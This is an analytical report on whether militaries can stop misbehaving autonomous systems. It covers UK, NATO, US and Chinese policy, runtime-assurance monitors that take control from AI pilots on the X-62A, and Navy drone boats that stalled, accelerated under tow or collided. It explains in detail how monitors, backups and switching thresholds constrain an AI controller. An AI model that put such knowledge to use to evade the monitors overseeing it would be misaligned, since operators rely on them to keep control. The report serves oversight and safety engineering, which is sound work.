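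For those situations, teams have to consider whether the system should "fail safe" or "fail operational". A patrol drone that loses its position could fail safe by circling away from other aircraft. A ship's defensive gun might have to fail operational by continuing to fire under simpler software, because the ship could be lost if the gun stopped during an attack. Crews also need to practise unusual situations that force them back to manual methods, which might have helped the Patriot crews of 2003.

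After an update, testers must check new behaviours as well as old ones. In the earlier example of a loitering munition that could not abort from its new "re-attack" state, repeating the old trials did not reveal the fault. British testers would have to try the new state, but they would find the fault only if they ordered an abort while the munition was in that state.

JSP 936 sets no maximum stopping time or minimum reliability for a stop. It requires monitoring "at an appropriate rate", which might mean every second for a drone and every month for personnel software. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) found that the ministry had not yet turned this duty into specific contract terms. Without such terms, a supplier could refuse to hand over the data needed for monitoring.

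### How far Britain has got

The ministry described JSP 936 in 2024 as an "aiming point" because many of the supporting tools were still in development. In October 2025 it judged its implementation to be at a "formative stage", and its senior officers all reported a shortage of qualified people. Its public report on the officers' first year gives no example of a system being suspended or withdrawn. Such cases may exist, but outsiders cannot tell from the report whether the withdrawal rule works.

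The public also cannot read the risk assessment toolkit in JSP 936's second part, according to *Supporting Resources*, a web page for an AI ethics tool made with the ministry's research laboratory. A handbook that the ministry's AI centre published in 2026 sets out how development teams should pass problems upwards, but its section on law, ethics and governance was still in development when Whittaker reviewed it in *AI and Defence*.

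Britain has started to build the AI Model Arena, which tests models in realistic missions and under simulated attack. CSIS noted that the arena had not been permanently established, and that nobody had defined how its results should inform monitoring after deployment. If that were defined, a model's test scores could serve as a baseline, and a drop in performance after deployment would trigger a new evaluation.

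The UK Ministry of Defence wants to move faster. In its *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026), the Defence Secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff and three senior officials urged staff to "be bold" in using AI. They promised to develop the ministry's legal and ethical framework and to explore ways to evaluate any model rapidly, but did not mention suspending systems that misbehave. JSP 936 was due for review by November 2026.

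### NATO's principle and its unfinished standard

NATO adopted six principles for military AI in October 2021. The governability principle repeats the American phrase about detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. It then calls for "the ability to take steps, such as disengagement or deactivation of systems", when a system shows unintended behaviour. This wording is looser than the American text because, with "such as", a member could argue that lowering a drone's speed limit also counts. NATO also added a call for appropriate interaction between people and machines.

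In October 2022 NATO's defence ministers set up the Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to put the principles into practice. The board first met in February 2023 and began work on a certification standard. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Starts Work on Artificial Intelligence Certification Standard* (2023) said the standard was due by the end of that year. A timeline in NATO's *Innovation and technology adoption*, updated in November 2026, records the board's creation and first meeting but no finished standard. The board may have issued one without announcing it. Breaking Defense reported that the Pentagon had helped NATO adapt the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, and that NATO's version was not public.

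Even a finished standard might provide little evidence of whether a particular drone stops. The board's mandate is for a process standard, which will be used to assess how an organisation develops and manages AI. An assessor could confirm that a programme has a procedure for testing its stop function without checking how often the drone stopped. NATO also relies on project leaders to assess their own work. Its members own most of the alliance's weapons and may choose whether to use the board's tools, so the standard would not bind the forces that operate those weapons.

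Practical testing may develop separately. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 calls for an alliance-wide testing network, and in March 2026 a range in Latvia began its first test campaign for uncrewed systems. The timeline entry for the campaign does not describe the tests, so it is not evidence that testers tried stopping a system.

### The Political Declaration

The United States launched the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* at The Hague in February 2023. It calls on states to adopt safeguards against failures, such as the ability to detect unintended consequences and respond to unintended behaviour, for example by disengaging or deactivating the system. NATO's principle also gives disengagement as an example. The declaration calls for a responsible human chain of command, but leaves each state to decide who in that chain can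 stop a system.

By November 2023, 47 states had endorsed the US declaration on responsible military use of AI, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China, Russia, Israel and Ukraine were absent from an earlier list, according to DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*.

The State Department describes the declaration as "non-legally binding guidelines", according to MeriTalk's *State Dept Offers Best Practices for International Military Use of AI*. A government can therefore ignore it without formally withdrawing, so the list of endorsers is weak evidence of what their forces do in 2026. The disengagement clause adds little for the United States, because Directive 3000.09 and the governable principle contain the same requirement.

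### Who must be told, and who may suspend a system?

Directive 3000.09 names the officials who approve an autonomous weapon, but it does not appear to name anyone who must be told about misbehaviour or who may suspend a whole type of weapon. JSP 936 requires suspension but does not specify who orders it either. British project owners are supposed to report significant risks to more senior officials, but JSP 936 sets no separate duty or deadline for reporting an incident. NATO's principles and the Political Declaration leave national governments to decide who must be told and who may order a suspension.

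This matters less for a single machine, since a commander can order a crew to stop using almost any equipment. It matters more when many units use the same software. Suppose four squadrons fly drones with a fault that makes one ignore its boundary, on average, once every 500 flight hours. Each squadron flies 250 hours a month, so it expects 0.5 incidents a month, and the four together expect two. If the incidents occur independently and λ is the expected number, the chance of seeing at least two in a month is:

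1 − e^(−λ)(1 + λ)

This is about 9% for one squadron and about 59% for someone who receives reports from all four. A squadron commander who sees one incident may reasonably treat it as a glitch. A central office could recognise a pattern and ground the fleet, but only if it has the reports and the authority to act.

Britain has the beginnings of a system for reporting AI incidents. *Laying the Groundwork* describes responsible-AI officers in individual units who can report them, much as safety officers report accidents, and calls early examples a model for success. It does not say how many units have these officers or whether the officers can suspend an AI system.

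In a coalition, British officials must check that foreign AI meets British policy before their own forces use it, but they have no authority over a system that an ally operates. After a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado in 2003, it was up to American commanders whether the batteries kept firing. JSP 936 contains no specific duty to warn allies when a shared system misbehaves.

### What China has said

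At The Hague in February 2023, more than 60 countries, including China and the United States, signed a non-binding call for responsible military AI. The South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence* reported that China preferred to work through the United Nations.

China had already said in a 2022 working paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons that acceptable weapons must remain under human control and that people must be able to suspend them at any time. It also listed being impossible to terminate as one feature of unacceptable weapons, alongside others such as lethality and indiscriminate killing. If a weapon must have every feature on the list to count as unacceptable, even a slow or unreliable off switch would keep it out of that category.

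The latest statements followed President Trump's meeting with President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes (The News International, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, 2026).

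These two formulations could lead to different rules. A Patriot battery in automatic mode determines when to fire, so it might violate the first unless switching it on counts as human involvement. It could satisfy the second if shooting down one missile is not a major military action. Neither requires that anyone be able to stop a system once it has started to act.

China said in its account of the meeting that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement Bessent described. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) pointed out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. They have announced no shared test or inspection under it. China's forces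 may have their own procedures for testing whether a system can be stopped, but these public statements do not describe any.

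## The X-62A test jet: software that takes control from an AI pilot

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software at Edwards Air Force Base in California. Machine-learning agents have flown it since December 2022, including in mock dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16. Pentagon, British and NATO policy largely leaves open whether a person or a machine should stop a misbehaving system. On the X-62A, a safety pilot can disengage the AI, and older, simpler software also takes control automatically when the jet gets close to a limit.

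### The flights of 2022 and 2023

AI agents flew the jet on 12 test flights between 1 and 16 December 2022, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. The laboratory's own agents fought a simulated opponent beyond visual range. Agents from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, practised close-range dogfighting against simulated aircraft. Engineers could swap agents on board within minutes.

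DARPA's agents learned to dogfight through reinforcement learning in "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The early simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a turn that would have broken a real jet. The team added that rule before the live flights.

*USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Engineers often rewrote the software overnight and flew it the next morning, according to Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*.

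The dogfights against a crewed F-16 took place in September 2023. The AI started with defensive manoeuvres, then flew attacking ones, and finally head-on passes in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. That was probably their closing speed, which would have put them a little over one second from colliding.

Officials withheld the results of the dogfights, citing national security, according to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024). The following month, Fortune (2024) reported about two dozen further flights and said some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots.

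Safety pilots were on board throughout and never had to use their switch during the dogfights. The programme manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the pilots had not needed to take control in the run-up either. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. By the formula used for flight termination systems, 21 flights without a failure would demonstrate only about 87% reliability at 95% confidence, and only if the same software had flown every time.

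### The safety trips

The statements about the pilots' switch also don't show how often the jet's automatic protection activated, and the Air Force does not appear to have published a figure. That protection dates from the late 1990s, long before anyone installed machine learning in the jet. The Air Current, an aviation news site, reports that the protection system monitors more than 200 limits. When the jet approaches one of them, a "safety trip" disengages the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot.

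Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip a pilot has to "almost take a breath for a second", because things still look bad at first and improve slowly. Unlike the Reaper that crashed at Kanoya, the X-62A steadies itself before the pilot has to fly it.

The experimental software runs alongside the original flight control computer, according to Calspan (2022), a company that supports the jet's tests. A bad update to the AI should therefore leave the protection intact, which is why engineers could change an agent and fly it again within hours. Although he called the agents "completely unproven robots", Gray told The Air Current that every AI flight counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than flying an ordinary F-16.

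### How runtime assurance works

The safety trips are an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple monitor watches a complex controller and can take over from it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain the general design. It has four parts: an untrusted controller, a monitor, a trusted backup and a switch. They work together many times a second:

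1. The untrusted controller, in this case the AI, issues a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor reads the jet's position, speed and attitude, and works out where the jet could be by the time the backup could take over.
3. If the backup could still keep the jet safe from all of those states, the switch lets the AI's command through unchanged.
4. Otherwise the switch cuts off the AI, and the backup flies the jet.
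5. Once the danger has passed, the switch returns control to the AI or to a person.

The monitor doesn't need information about how the AI reaches its decisions, so it could also work with a human pilot, as the ground-collision system on ordinary F-16s does.

A monitor must act while the jet can still avoid breaking a limit, because waiting until the limit is broken is always too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit the wall yet, but no brakes can stop it in time.

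The switching rule can be written with four symbols:

- x is the aircraft's current state, including its position and velocity.
- S is the set of states from which the backup, if it took over at once, could keep the aircraft within its limits from then on.
- τ is the reaction interval, the longest time that can pass between a check and the moment the backup takes effect if the next check fails.
- R(x, τ) is the set of all states that the AI could bring the aircraft to within that interval.

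The rule is then:

switch to the backup if R(x, τ) contains any state outside S

If a check passes, every state the AI can reach during the next interval is inside S. Either the next check passes too, or the backup takes over while the aircraft is still inside S and keeps it safe. Engineers can repeat this argument for each interval to show that the aircraft never breaks a limit, whatever the AI does. The proof assumes that they have calculated R and S correctly and that the aircraft starts with enough room.

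*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) describes a less cautious version, in which the monitor predicts only the next state that the AI's actual command would produce and switches to the backup if that state is unsafe. The AI has more freedom because the monitor checks only the command it gave, not dangerous ones it could have given. This version works only if the monitor can check each command before the aircraft carries it out.

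### A worked example

Consider vertical motion only. An AI is diving at 100 metres per second towards an altitude floor. The backup takes effect after 0.5 seconds and then accelerates the jet upwards at a net 40 m/s², roughly what a 5g pull provides once gravity is subtracted. If v is the descent speed and a the net upward acceleration, the height the jet loses before it levels out is:

vτ + v²/(2a) = 100 × 0.5 + 100²/(2 × 40) = 50 + 125 = 175 metres

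The switch must therefore come at or above 175 metres over the floor. The required height rises steeply with speed:

| Descent speed | Lost during the delay | Lost during the pull-up | Lowest safe switching height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m/s | 25 m | 31 m | 56 m |
| 100 m/s | 50 m | 125 m | 175 m |
| 150 m/s | 75 m | 281 m | 356 m |
| 200 m/s | 100 m | 500 m | 600 m |

These figures assume the AI holds the jet's speed steady during the half-second delay. The formal rule is stricter, because it covers anything the AI could do. If the AI could accelerate the jet downwards at 20 m/s² in that time, the jet would fall 52.5 metres and reach 110 m/s. The pull-up would then take 151 metres, so the software would have to take control at about 204 metres.

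In the steady dive, a safety pilot who needed three seconds to notice the problem and act would have to start reacting at 425 metres. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reports that Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, argued that people are too slow for this kind of combat. They can supervise an AI, he said, but "if you try to intervene, you're going to lose". Runtime assurance partly answers Kendall's objection, because people set the limits in advance and software enforces them in a fraction of a second.

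### The cost of a larger margin

An engineer might want the software to take control well above 175 metres. If the jet were heavier than expected and could accelerate upwards at only 30 m/s², it would need about 217 metres to stop descending, and switching at 175 metres would take it about 42 metres below the floor. But switching higher interrupts dives that the AI would have completed safely.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 dives at 100 m/s. In two of them, a fault stops it from pulling up. In the other 998, it pulls up as hard as the backup would, starting between 175 and 200 metres in 18 dives, between 200 and 250 in 80, between 250 and 300 in 200, and above 300 in the remaining 700.

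| Switching height | Takeovers | Needless takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| 175 m | 2 | 0 |
| 200 m | 20 | 18 |
| 250 m | 100 | 98 |
| 300 m | 300 | 298 |

All four settings catch both faults if the jet performs as expected. The 250-metre setting also handles the weaker pull-up, but it takes over needlessly 98 times. In a real fight, an opponent could exploit these takeovers by luring the AI into low dives, knowing the backup would break off each attack.

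If the monitor had precise measurements of the jet's weight and speed, engineers could keep the margin small without taking more risk.

### The system that pulls F-16s away from the ground

Ordinary F-16s have carried a runtime assurance system, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since autumn 2014. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

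The system repeatedly predicts the path of that recovery and compares it with a stored terrain map plus a safety buffer. It acts when the path reaches the buffer. On the F-16, the backup has only one manoeuvre, which is to roll the wings level and pull up at 5g. Pilots trust it partly because they are trained to do the same.

The designers' priorities for the system were, in order, to do no harm, not to interfere and to prevent collisions. It must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a part it relies on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, reduce the safety buffer for low flying or turn the system off.

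These choices reflect how easily false alarms would have made the system useless. One pilot told researchers that a single false "fly-up" would probably lead pilots to switch it off. In 1995, researchers tested how late the system should act by having pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. From the results, they decided that a recovery isn't a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

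That standard may not suit an AI. In the worked example, 1.5 seconds at 100 m/s is 150 metres, so any switch below 325 metres would meet the standard. Yet a switch at 300 metres would needlessly interrupt the invented AI in 298 of 1,000 dives, because it flies lower than a person would.

Auto GCAS has saved "a number of lives", Air & Space Forces Magazine reports. Hobbs and colleagues cite a reliability of 98%, which made test pilots trust the system more. A single percentage is hard to interpret because failing to prevent a collision can kill the pilot, while an unnecessary fly-up only spoils a manoeuvre. The rescues are the best evidence that software in service can safely take control from a pilot, but they come from a narrow task in which almost nobody wants the aircraft to continue on its path.

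The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed a comparable system, TACE, for testing autonomy on uncrewed aircraft. It sits between the experimental software and the autopilot. If the aircraft breaks a preset rule, for example by crossing a boundary, TACE blocks the experimental commands and sends the aircraft to a safe place. Unlike a flight termination system, it leaves testers with an aircraft they can fly again. TACE can also send the software data on simulated aircraft, so that testers can stage a near-collision with only one real aircraft in the air.

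### Sharing control instead of switching

A sudden takeover can be rough on the aircraft and its pilot, and control can switch back and forth between the AI and the backup if the AI keeps returning to the same limit. One remedy is to latch the switch, so the backup keeps control until the aircraft meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS does this by continuing its recovery until the jet is on a safe path.

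Another remedy is to blend the two sets of commands. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested this on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, calculates:

actual command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command

The backup's share of control, λ, is e^(−βh), where h measures how much room the jet has before it leaves the safe set, and β sets how sharply the backup's share rises as that room shrinks. When βh is 3, the backup has a 5% share. At 0.7 it has about half, and at zero it has full control.

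A human pilot stood in for the untrusted controller and tried to break the limits. Guardrails completed all 14 test points over five flights. It kept the jet between an altitude floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and turned it away from a virtual boundary while the pilot tried to fly towards it. The pilot kept some control throughout the altitude test.

The flights also revealed problems. The jet exceeded its limit of 4g by fractions of a g because the software uses a simplified model of how the jet's controls respond. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as the pilot and the backup pushed against each other. The guardrails also began to intervene relatively far above the floor, which is the trade-off from the worked example. A sharper blend would reduce the bobbing and the early interventions, but would leave the pilot with less control close to the limit.

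Singletary and colleagues stress that the safety guarantee depends on the model of the aircraft. A determined human attacker tests the limits well, but an AI can issue commands faster and might find weaknesses that a person would miss. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a neural network under a similar filter, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

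### Results up to 2026

In February 2026 Lockheed Martin announced that its AI had flown the X-62A through more than 100 missile-evasion test points. The Aviationist (2026) reports that engineers corrected and reloaded the AI within hours and that safety pilots could disengage it. Student test pilots also gave feedback on software that compares an agent's behaviour in flight with its behaviour in simulation. The software could help with the detection half of the governable principle, because an agent can start to behave oddly long before it approaches a flight limit.

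*X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that AI agents used live data from an infrared sensor to carry out 27 intercepts of airborne targets in eight flights in April 2026. *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (Kohler) describes a parallel programme that tested improved safety rules for keeping autonomous vehicles within limits set by users. The programme also put another company's agent on the jet, which was useful because a monitor that works with only one supplier's AI would have limited value.

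By July 2026 an AI agent was also flying a standard F-16 in tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. An added kit connects the AI to the jet's controls without altering the core software. The pilot uses a switch to move between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026). The next phase will test several agents in flight and prepare for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

Uncrewed aircraft will need a different fallback because they have no pilot on board to take over after a safety trip. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish a recovery controller, which only gets the aircraft out of danger, from a reversionary controller, which can complete the rest of the task. The simpler recovery controller is enough for the X-62A because a person on board can land the jet. An uncrewed aircraft with a broken AI and no radio link would need trusted software that could fly it home.

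### Where runtime assurance falls short

The monitor can enforce a limit only if it can measure, in real time, how close the aircraft is to it. If the altitude reading is 100 metres too high, the backup in the worked example will take over at a true height of 75 metres instead of the 175 it needs. Auto GCAS therefore checks its own inputs and shuts itself off when a supporting part fails. This prevents a faulty sensor from triggering a dangerous manoeuvre but leaves the pilot unprotected. Engineers can instead plan for the worst plausible error, but this requires a larger margin and causes more needless takeovers.

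The backup must also work in every situation where the switch might activate it. A hard pull-up gets a jet away from the ground but could put it in the path of another aircraft, a real danger when two jets pass 2,000 feet apart. A related system for avoiding mid-air collisions evaluates nine manoeuvres instead of one. More manoeuvres make a safe escape more likely but give engineers more to verify.

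Hobbs and colleagues ask "who checks the checker?" Defenders of runtime assurance reply that the monitor and backup can be much simpler than the AI, so engineers can test them far more thoroughly. Engineers also don't need to repeat those tests whenever the AI changes. The X-62A supports this reply, since its safety trips stayed the same while engineers changed 100,000 lines of other code.

A good backup does not remove the need for a reliable AI, however. If an AI makes a potentially fatal mistake once every 100 flight hours, and the backup fails in 2% of those cases, the aircraft would suffer an unprotected mistake every 5,000 hours. Commercial aviation requires some catastrophic failures to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Meeting that standard with this AI would require a backup that fails no more than once in ten million attempts, and nobody could demonstrate that rate by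 flying.

Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it. They still see it as a near-term route to certifying autonomous aircraft. In April 2024 the test pilot school's commandant, Colonel James Valpiani, told Breaking Defense that there was no path yet to certify an aircraft flown by machine learning.

The most serious gap for weapons is that a flight-safety monitor cannot detect that a target is wrong. An AI can intercept an airliner instead of a bomber without exceeding any of the 200 limits. The Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado would have passed an equivalent check.

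Engineers can add rules about weapons as well as flight. DefenseScoop reported that DARPA's team trained and tested its agents to respect weapons engagement zones and to keep a clear line of fire. A monitor could enforce such rules because it can measure the positions and angles they depend on. However, a shot could satisfy these rules and still be aimed at the wrong aircraft.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most earlier work checks whether a vehicle is about to crash or leave the road, and proposes checking whether each high-level command still lets the vehicle complete its mission. The monitor checks whether the vehicle can reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted regions and stay within its remaining budget. A similar monitor for a fighter could reject an intercept that would leave too little fuel to get home. It would still need someone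 to specify the right target, and a reliable way to recognise it.

A person could also approve each target while software protects the flight. Kendall's objection about speed is weaker here, because choosing a target often allows more time than avoiding a crash. If an AI detects an aircraft 40 kilometres away and closes at 500 metres per second, a person has up to 80 seconds before the two meet, and less if the AI must fire from a distance. That would usually be enough for the invented Patriot crew, who needed 16 seconds. A dogfight at 2,000 feet would not allow enough time, so the person would have to approve the opponent before the fight began.

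## Navy drone boats and the reduced test office

The US Navy's small drone boats have nobody on board, whereas the X-62A always had a pilot who could take over after a safety trip. One company may build a boat's hull while another supplies the software that steers it. In three incidents during tests in 2025, a group of boats stopped when the Navy wanted them to move, a boat sped up while a crew was towing it, and another boat ran into one that had stalled. In May 2025, the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office, to cut about two-thirds of its civilian posts.

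### The boats that stopped

The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats in May 2025 when the boats rejected their inputs and idled automatically. They relied on Lattice, autonomy software from the defence company Anduril. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, which excerpts a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the boats as "dead" in the water and a potential hazard to other vessels in the exercise. Military crews towed them to shore overnight, working until 9 a.m.

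The boats had already put themselves into an idle fallback state, so nobody needed a stop button. An idle boat stays afloat, which makes idling seem a sensible fallback, but it also drifts. A current of half a metre per second would carry it 14.4 kilometres in eight hours.

A fault that many boats share also makes the fallback state harder to manage. If two support boats each needed 40 minutes to tow in one drone boat and return, they could easily recover one disabled boat, but recovering 30 would take ten hours. Testing one boat at a time would not reveal this problem, just as testing a single Patriot battery would not have revealed interference between several.

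The Navy said the exercise was handled safely, but four sailors complained of continuous safety and security violations in a routine follow-up report. They said Anduril's representatives had misguided the military, and warned of "extreme risk to force" and possible deaths unless someone immediately fixed the software configuration and checked it.

### The boats that kept going

Reuters reported in an August 2025 investigation that a drone boat built by BlackSea Technologies had suddenly accelerated in June while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and its captain went into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical attention.

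The collision happened in July off California, during a test meant to show off the Pentagon's top autonomous boats. One boat stalled, and while officials scrambled to fix a software glitch, a second boat struck the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and crashed back into the water. One boat was BlackSea's and the other was from its rival Saronic. *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the moving boat as approaching at high speed and apparently continuing on its course afterwards.

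That suggests no operator or onboard monitor stopped the boat promptly, though a brief clip is weak evidence. Reuters' account does not mention anyone trying to stop it. An operator might not have had time. At an illustrative speed of 15 metres per second, the boat would cover 240 metres in the 16 seconds that the hypothetical Patriot crew needed to notice a problem and act. An onboard monitor could react faster if its sensors detected the obstacle.

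An unnamed person with direct knowledge of both accidents, cited by Reuters, blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. Such a breakdown could disable the stop function if the stop command uses the same connection. Test ranges avoid this problem in aircraft and missiles by giving the termination system its own receiver and power supply. A boat could have a similar receiver wired to an engine cut-off. Using it would be much less expensive than terminating an aircraft or missile, because stopping a boat does not destroy it.

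The crew towing the BlackSea boat needed a simpler safeguard, a physical switch to deactivate the engine before anyone attached a tow line. Disengaging a boat's autonomy can leave the engine under the software's control, so a stray command could start it again. The boat may have had such a switch, in which case the questions are whether the crew had used it and whether they had been trained to.

After the July collision, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, indefinitely paused a contract with L3Harris worth almost $20 million. L3Harris, whose software controlled some of the boats, said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause of the accidents or the pause. By then, the Navy office that bought the boats was under review and might be closed, after what Reuters' sources called a series of setbacks.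 The Navy does not appear to have published what it changed on the boats, or whether anyone then tested whether the boats would stop.

### Is this what testing is for?

Anduril answered its critics by agreeing that "we do fail … a lot". According to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*, the company replied that more than 200 of its engineers run thousands of tests a year, and that large exercises are the right place to discover that systems built on different assumptions do not work together. Anduril said crews had towed in "several" boats because of a software fault, and that testing resumed only after a fix. Semafor's *Anduril CEO* similarly argued that a company is doing very well if test failures are the worst that critics can find. The Pentagon told Reuters that it tests drones through a "competitive and iterative approach".

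This defence has considerable merit. A drone boat that has never failed a test has probably had easy tests, and it is better to discover a fault off California than in the Taiwan Strait. The defence is strongest for the July collision, which seems to have damaged only machines. It also applies to the original fault in May, because the boats were idling and people had time to respond.

That argument doesn't work for the capsizing, where the first clear sign of the fault was that a captain ended up in the water. A test programme can accept a high rate of failure only if it keeps people out of reach of the failures, and towing a boat puts people close to it. Before anyone towed the boat, engineers could have tied it to a dock and checked for unexpected acceleration, or fed it garbled commands in a simulator. The sailors' complaint in May was also about danger to people rather than failure itself.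 They warned that the configuration of Anduril's software could kill someone if it went uncorrected. Nothing public shows that this software shared a fault with the BlackSea drone boat that accelerated under tow a few weeks later.

Anduril also argued that an "85 percent solution" in soldiers' hands is better than a perfect one that arrives too late. That may be true of a boat's range or cameras, but it is a poor standard for a stop function, which would fail about once in every seven attempts if it worked only 85 percent of the time.

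### The cut to DOT&E

Congress created DOT&E in 1983, after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and an anti-aircraft gun that had failed its tests. On 27 May 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate every function the law did not require. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). According to Scanlon, the memorandum ended contractor support within seven days and projected savings of $300 million a year.

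GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of authorised civilian posts before the order, just after it, and once the office had begun to recover:

| Part of DOT&E | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
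| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Other sources give different figures for the office's size before the cuts. GAO's briefing slides list 126 authorised civilian posts, while a defence official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military staff. All the sources give the same target of 30 civilians, to which the order added 15 military personnel.

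The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 to 173. Some had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed its attention. Even with the shorter list, the average number of programmes per civilian post rose from about three in May 2025 to almost six that June, and was still nearly four in January 2026. These averages understate the specialists' workload because the posts include administrators. Staff told GAO that they had taken on programmes in fields they did not know. They also lost access to test data for about two months because a contractor held it. The reorganisation closed the directorate whose work included emerging technologies. The cyber and space units recovered faster than most of the office.

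The cut to the test office quickly drew objections. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called it "reckless and damaging", and Senator Warren's office (2025) published her warning that it would "cost service members' lives". A former Trump administration official doubted that "a couple of handfuls of people" could do everything the law required. In an August 2026 letter released by Senator Warren's office (2026), members of both armed services committees complained that the Pentagon still had not produced an analysis justifying the cut. By then, Congress had passed a law requiring the department to request enough money for the office to do its job.

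The loss of senior civilians could matter as much as the cut in staff numbers. DOT&E's deputy directors used to rank roughly with two-star generals, and the reorganisation replaced them with more junior staff who have no power to supervise. They may find it harder to tell an admiral that a drone boat does not stop.

In November 2025, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument was that slow buying also endangers troops. GAO found a greater chance of undocumented faults reaching troops, but did not identify a weapon in which that had happened. Such a case would be hard to find, though, because the people who would have documented the fault have left.

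### What the next annual report showed

DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the first since the cut, gives the department some support. The office judged testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partly adequate in six and inadequate in four, which was in line with the previous nine years. But the fiscal year ended only four months after Hegseth's order, which means that much of the work predates it.

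The report has chapters on several uncrewed aircraft, but none named for a drone boat. The previous year's edition covered one, the Marine Corps' Long Range Unmanned Surface Vessel, according to Defense Daily's *Marine Corps To Shift LRUSV To Major Capability Pathway in 2027*. Before the cut, DOT&E had been working with the maritime autonomy community on test methods. The office may have been overseeing drone boats even without a chapter on them, because a programme can be on the oversight list in a year with no testing to report.

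A programme can qualify for that list by exceeding a cost threshold, by attracting strong interest from Congress or the Pentagon, or by providing a critical combat capability. A fleet of cheap drone boats that the Navy buys through many small contracts could fall below the cost threshold, and its inclusion would then depend on someone's judgement about the other two criteria.

On AI, the report mostly describes what testers still need. DOT&E wanted simulated ranges for testing autonomous systems under realistic conditions, and more people with the software and data skills to measure the risks of AI. It planned to study what expertise the department's test workforce had lost in the recent reductions. It also called for "extreme measures" to reduce or eliminate the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing. Combining tests could expose a faulty stop function earlier,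 but it risks relying on contractors' staff, who know what the boat is about to do, for evidence that an ordinary crew can stop it.

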